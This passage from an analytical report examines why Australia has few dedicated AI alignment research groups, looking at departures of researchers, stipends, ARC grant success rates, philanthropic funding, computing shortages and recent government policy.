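Others would call the division artificial. Nickels names both Snoswell and Erfani as ADM+S members who contributed to the 2024 safety forum. Snoswell is also on the strict list, and Erfani works on backdoors. Most of the growth in safety papers has also come from outside dedicated organisations. Of the 954 papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a known link to a safety organisation or funder. A country could therefore do useful alignment research without any group that calls its work alignment.

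This is a good reason not to sort individual researchers too rigidly, but it does not remove the imbalance. A lawyer who can trace responsibility for a false welfare debt and a computer scientist who can test a model for a hidden goal both help prevent harm, but neither can easily do the other's job, and Australia has many more people with the lawyer's kind of skill. If a government agency needed a team tomorrow to check whether a frontier model was deceiving its overseers, most of the 230 members of ADM+S could not help with the check itself, and few of the 14 people on the strict list have published experiments on large models.

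## Why dedicated alignment groups are scarce in Australian universities

A dedicated alignment group would have a leader, several researchers and students who work mainly on alignment, and funding that lasts for years. The Collective at Federation and Deakin comes closest in Australia, but its members spend much of their time on other projects.

The best-supported causes are attractive jobs elsewhere and, for at least one team, a shortage of money. Job cuts also broke up one relevant group of philosophers. Grant panels, scarce computing power, a strong AI ethics community and the lack of a frontier AI company may all have contributed, but nobody has measured their effects. Many of the usual explanations, such as low doctoral stipends, apply to every field, so they cannot explain on their own why alignment has so few groups.

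### Posts elsewhere

Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike, Tom Everitt and Elliot Catt went from ANU to DeepMind. Edmund Lau went to the UK AI Security Institute, Seth Lazar went to Johns Hopkins, and Daniel Murfet left Melbourne for Timaeus. Three of these seven researchers led groups. On the strict count, 14 researchers are still in Australia.

Pay is easiest to compare at the start of a career. In early 2025 Timaeus advertised research jobs at US$70,000 to US$140,000 (roughly A$110,000 to A$220,000), and its research scientist role required only a bachelor's degree. The base stipend for a doctoral student in 2025 was A$33,511, rising to A$34,315 in 2026 and A$35,550 in 2027, according to the Department of Education's *Research Training Program*. Universities can pay more, up to A$53,608 in 2026, and the University of Technology Sydney offers A$40,500 (UTS, *Australian Government Research Training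 Program Stipend*). Stipends are tax-free, which narrows the gap, but even the 2026 maximum is about half the lowest Timaeus salary.

Gardner-Russell and Jon-Buckley write in *Australia undermined its research ambition before the Serd ink was dry* (2026) that doctoral candidates do 54 per cent of university research hours and live below the poverty line. They represent postgraduate students, so they have an interest in the matter, but employers largely agree. The Monash Graduate Association's *Monash Stipend Policy Briefing* (2026) lists Universities Australia and the Group of Eight, an association of research-intensive universities, among the supporters of higher stipends.

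However, ANU trained alignment researchers despite low stipends. Everitt was still there in 2018, when the base stipend was $27,082, according to the Department of Education's *Historical stipend rates for postgraduate research students*. Graduates' alternatives have changed more than the stipend. By 2025 a graduate could go straight into a paid alignment job, and the Timaeus posts were remote, so taking one did not necessarily mean leaving Australia.

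Salary is a weaker explanation for the professors' departures. Lazar moved to another university, and Murfet gave up a tenured post to join Timaeus, a young non-profit. The chance to lead a full-time team may have mattered more. Timaeus had about US$2.5 million for 2025, more than the combined funding of five average ARC Discovery Projects over their full terms.

The pull from abroad is strong, but a government can limit its effect. Canada is even closer to the American laboratories, and it has kept some of its researchers by giving them long-term posts as national AI chairs.

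### Grant rules and panels

In the 2025 and 2026 rounds of the Australian Research Council (ARC) Discovery Projects scheme, applicants first submitted a two-page outline, which three members of the ARC's College of Experts assessed. Only shortlisted applicants could submit a full application. The ARC's *Review of the Discovery Projects 2-step application process* (2026) reports that 12.9 per cent of outlines led to a grant in 2025 and 13.3 per cent in 2026, compared with an average success rate of 19.3 per cent over the previous five rounds. At the 2026 rate, a team with average chances would need seven or eight attempts for each grant.

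The lower rate does not mean that the ARC funded fewer projects. It funded 421 in 2024 and 538 in 2026, but the short outline attracted many more applicants. Success also varied with who applied and in which field:

| Applications in the 2026 round | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Humanities and creative arts | 18.4% |
| Mathematics, physics, chemistry and earth sciences | 14.4% |
| Engineering, information and computing | 12.2% |
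| Social, behavioural and economic sciences | 11.3% |
| Researchers up to 5 years into their careers | 5.4% |
| Researchers 16 or more years into their careers | 14.9% |
| Teams with a College of Experts member | 27.0% |
| Teams without one | 12.1% |

Successful grant applicants waited about ten months for a decision in the 2025 round and almost a year in 2026. By contrast, Timaeus closed job applications in mid-February 2025 and wanted people to start in April. A year's wait does little harm to a pure theory project, but if a proposal is to test current AI systems, those models may be obsolete before the money arrives.

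The Australian Research Council itself provides the best evidence that the process disadvantages new fields. It accepts that specialists may not have directly reviewed outlines in emerging or highly specialised sub-fields, and that two pages were often too few to explain a large interdisciplinary project. Some strong projects scored poorly as outlines and much better as full applications. Alignment proposals often combine computing with mathematics or philosophy, so they could easily have had the same problems.

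Other figures in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. The early-career rate is based on only 204 applications, and younger researchers have a separate award. The ARC attributes the success of College members to their seniority and track records, and a gap of about 12 percentage points already existed before the two-step process began.

The timing also suggests that grant rules aren't the main cause. Hutter left ANU in 2019, and the success rate in the Discovery round announced that November was 23 per cent. The ARC has also supported relevant work, including Lazar's fellowship, the Sydney project on jailbreaks and the project that backed Hutter and Michael Cohen's paper on pessimistic agents. No figure is available for how many alignment proposals the ARC has rejected. If researchers submitted only a few, the panels can't be responsible for the shortage.

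### Philanthropic money

The most direct evidence of a funding problem is the Collective's complaint that a lack of money slowed its safety work. Its Founders Pledge grant paid for only one research assistant, and the team then asked donors on Manifund, a crowdfunding site, to fund the same person for another year. Its minimum funding goal covered a six-month pilot using data that other researchers had already collected. Rehiring the assistant would have saved the time a newcomer needs to learn the team's code, a saving lost whenever there is a gap between grants.

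The $127,000 Founders Pledge grant was less than a fifth of the average Discovery Project grant, although safety researchers could probably start using it much sooner than money from a general panel. Other safety grants are larger. The Canadian projects that Brooks describes each receive up to C$165,000 a year, and the Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million.

But foundations have also given Australian researchers much more. The MINT Lab received about US$1.5 million from three grants while it was at ANU, and Coefficient Giving paid for the AI Risk Repository. Australian groups can therefore win funding despite their distance from donors in California and London. The MINT Lab's director still moved to the United States, so a group built with philanthropic money may not stay in Australia.

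### Computing power

Australian academics lack computing power. Those working on AI compete with climate scientists, chemists and other researchers for time on two national supercomputers, Gadi in Canberra and Setonix in Perth. For 2026, researchers submitted 245 applications for more than 2.2 billion hours of computing time, nearly three times what was available. Garland reports in *While AI Data Centres Boom, Public Research Hits a Wall* that the success rate fell from the usual 70 to 80 per cent to around 45 per cent. In a submission to a federal survey on research infrastructure, Li (2025) complained of long queues on both machines and said that Gadi's software was too old for some AI research.

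Setonix has more than 750 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, according to Data Center Dynamics. Universities and research organisations also have their own machines. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) counts 2,241 GPUs serving more than 6,000 researchers in 2024, or about one for every three.

Researchers' access to computing power could get worse. In October 2026, Information Age's *Australia's top supercomputer may see 'closure' if not replaced* reported evidence to an inquiry that Setonix might have to close without a replacement. But a university can evidently find the money for AI computing if it considers it important enough. Information Age's *Australian universities turn to AI supercomputers* describes a $60 million AI supercomputer at Monash University, which employs Susan Wei, one of the founders of the Melbourne work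 on neural network training.

Computing shortages do not explain why so few groups formed. Hutter's theory needed hardly any computing power, and the Collective tested its agents in tiny grid worlds. Murfet left even though the Melbourne mathematicians did some of their most important experiments on networks with at most a few million parameters.

A shortage of computing power may matter more once a group wants to scale up its experiments. When Murfet joined Timaeus, it was advertising for an engineer to extend its experiments to models with about 100 billion parameters, more than 30,000 times the size of the language model in the group's study of training stages. An Australian university would have struggled to provide the computing power for this. The shortage is a plausible reason why Australia has so few people who run experiments on large models, but a poor explanation for the lack of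 theorists.

### No frontier company at home

No company develops frontier AI models in Australia, so academics cannot easily work part-time at a laboratory or watch a large training run. Peter Vamplew told Federation University that "big tech" generally builds the AI people use, so the Collective has to develop workable ideas, publish them and hope that industry takes them up.

The lack of a frontier AI company in Australia helps explain where alignment researchers went, but it is a weaker explanation for why universities did not replace them. Hutter arrived in Canberra in 2006, four years before Shane Legg and others founded DeepMind, so a university could start an alignment group without a frontier company anywhere in the world. DeepMind's growth later helped break up the ANU group. A frontier company in Sydney might have kept Hutter and Everitt in the country, but it could also have hired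 them away from the university.

### Job cuts

The closure of the Dianoia Institute, where J. Dmitri Gallow and Simon Goldstein worked on AI catastrophe, is the clearest case of an employer removing the conditions this kind of research needs. Academics elsewhere may now be more cautious about leaving tenured jobs to join a new institute, though nobody seems to have asked them whether they are.

Gardner-Russell and Jon-Buckley report that CSIRO lost 800 positions in the 18 months to May 2026. The agency's researchers supervise about 600 research students, so cuts there also affect universities. Citing a government review, Gardner-Russell and Jon-Buckley also report that competitive federal grants fell by 19 per cent over 12 years.

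Even so, cuts explain few of the losses in alignment research. Hutter, Murfet and Lazar all left for other posts, and CSIRO was already shrinking when it began its scalable oversight project. The government has also given CSIRO another $387.4 million over four years, according to the Australian Academy of Science's *A starting point, not a solution*.

### An established AI ethics community

The $33.4 million ARC grant to ADM+S shows that Australia had public money for AI research. It may also mean that AI ethics researchers, who were better organised, set the agenda before alignment researchers could. Students tend to choose topics that an available supervisor knows, and funders ask established experts what matters. ADM+S can offer far more supervisors and advisers than alignment research can.

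There is no evidence that ADM+S took money from an alignment group. The grant came from a scheme for large teams at several universities. The whole alignment field was still small in 2019, and its researchers do not seem to have been able to bid. If the ARC had turned ADM+S down, the money would probably have gone to another large centre, perhaps in physics or biology.

Lazar's career suggests that ethics funding can help alignment research. His MINT Lab grew out of ANU's Humanising Machine Intelligence project and later worked on AI agents and catastrophic risk. The field's small size is a more likely obstacle. With 14 people at half a dozen employers, it would have trouble assembling a team for a Centre of Excellence, and it can't easily grow without large grants.

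### What governments now offer universities

Australia's AI Safety Institute, the National AI Plan's main safety measure, is inside government. For researchers outside government, the May 2026 budget added up to $70 million for an "AI Accelerator" round of cooperative research centre grants. The round could fund a substantial centre for testing AI agents if a company wanted one. But the Australian Academy of Science describes the round's purpose as expanding national AI capability and commercialisation, which is a poor fit for a mathematician studying hidden goals in AI systems.

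The same budget redirected about $800 million in uncommitted funds from a programme that helps universities commercialise research. The budget also provided money for Australia to join Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, if the two sides agree on a treaty. Membership could help alignment researchers work with European groups. The budget did not deal with the ageing supercomputers.

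The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Ambitious Australia* (2026), a federal review of research, had appeared two months earlier. It recommended stipends of $50,000, initially for 1,000 doctoral students in priority areas, according to Times Higher Education's *All-or-nothing R&D reforms ‘will prevent Australia’s stagnation’*. CAPA, the national postgraduate association, lists technology among those areas, so alignment students might qualify. The budget did not fund the proposal, and even $50,000 would be less than half the lowest salary Timaeus offered in 2025.

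The ARC may be able to help more cheaply by running a small call dedicated to alignment research. It concluded from its review that short outlines work best when a scheme targets particular research problems, as this one would, because assessors can quickly see which proposals fit. The ARC could also recruit specialist assessors for the call, perhaps from overseas, which would address the weakness it has admitted in its general rounds. The schemes it has announced so far are open to all fields.

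In November 2026 a parliamentary committee recommended an AI safety regulator, an idea the prime minister had already raised that month. The committee's report makes more than 40 recommendations, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, and none is yet law. A regulator would give students a reason to learn to test advanced models, but in its first years it might recruit from the same few people that universities need as teachers.

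### Would researchers do more good abroad?

Someone who cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe might not want Australia to keep its alignment researchers, because the risk is global and the companies that train the most capable models are overseas. A researcher at DeepMind or Anthropic can test an idea on a frontier model and persuade colleagues to use it, while the same person at an Australian university might spend months applying for a grant that pays for one assistant. Leike's career supports this view, since he did his most influential work on alignment after he left ANU.

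The usual reply appeals to the national interest. The Strategist's *As tensions grow, an Australian AI safety institute is a no-brainer* (2025) warned that other countries could use Australia's dependence on them for technical safety as a bargaining chip. It quoted Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher at Oxford, who feared that the country would have "little say on the AI systems that will increasingly affect its future". Ord was supporting a government institute, not university groups, and he wrote his own influential book on existential risk while working in Britain. The national interest is a good reason to have people in Australia who can test foreign models, but a weaker reason to keep a theorist whose results anyone can read.

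A better argument for university groups is that they train people who later go abroad. Hutter supervised Leike at ANU, and Murfet supervised Lau and Liam Carroll at Melbourne. Overseas laboratories benefited from that teaching without paying for it. When a group's leader moves to a laboratory, the laboratory gains one experienced researcher, but the university may stop training new ones. Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many students the leader would have taught and whether they could have learned the subject elsewhere. Programmes such as MATS now train many new alignment researchers, so losing a supervisor matters less than it did in 2016, at least for students who can travel.
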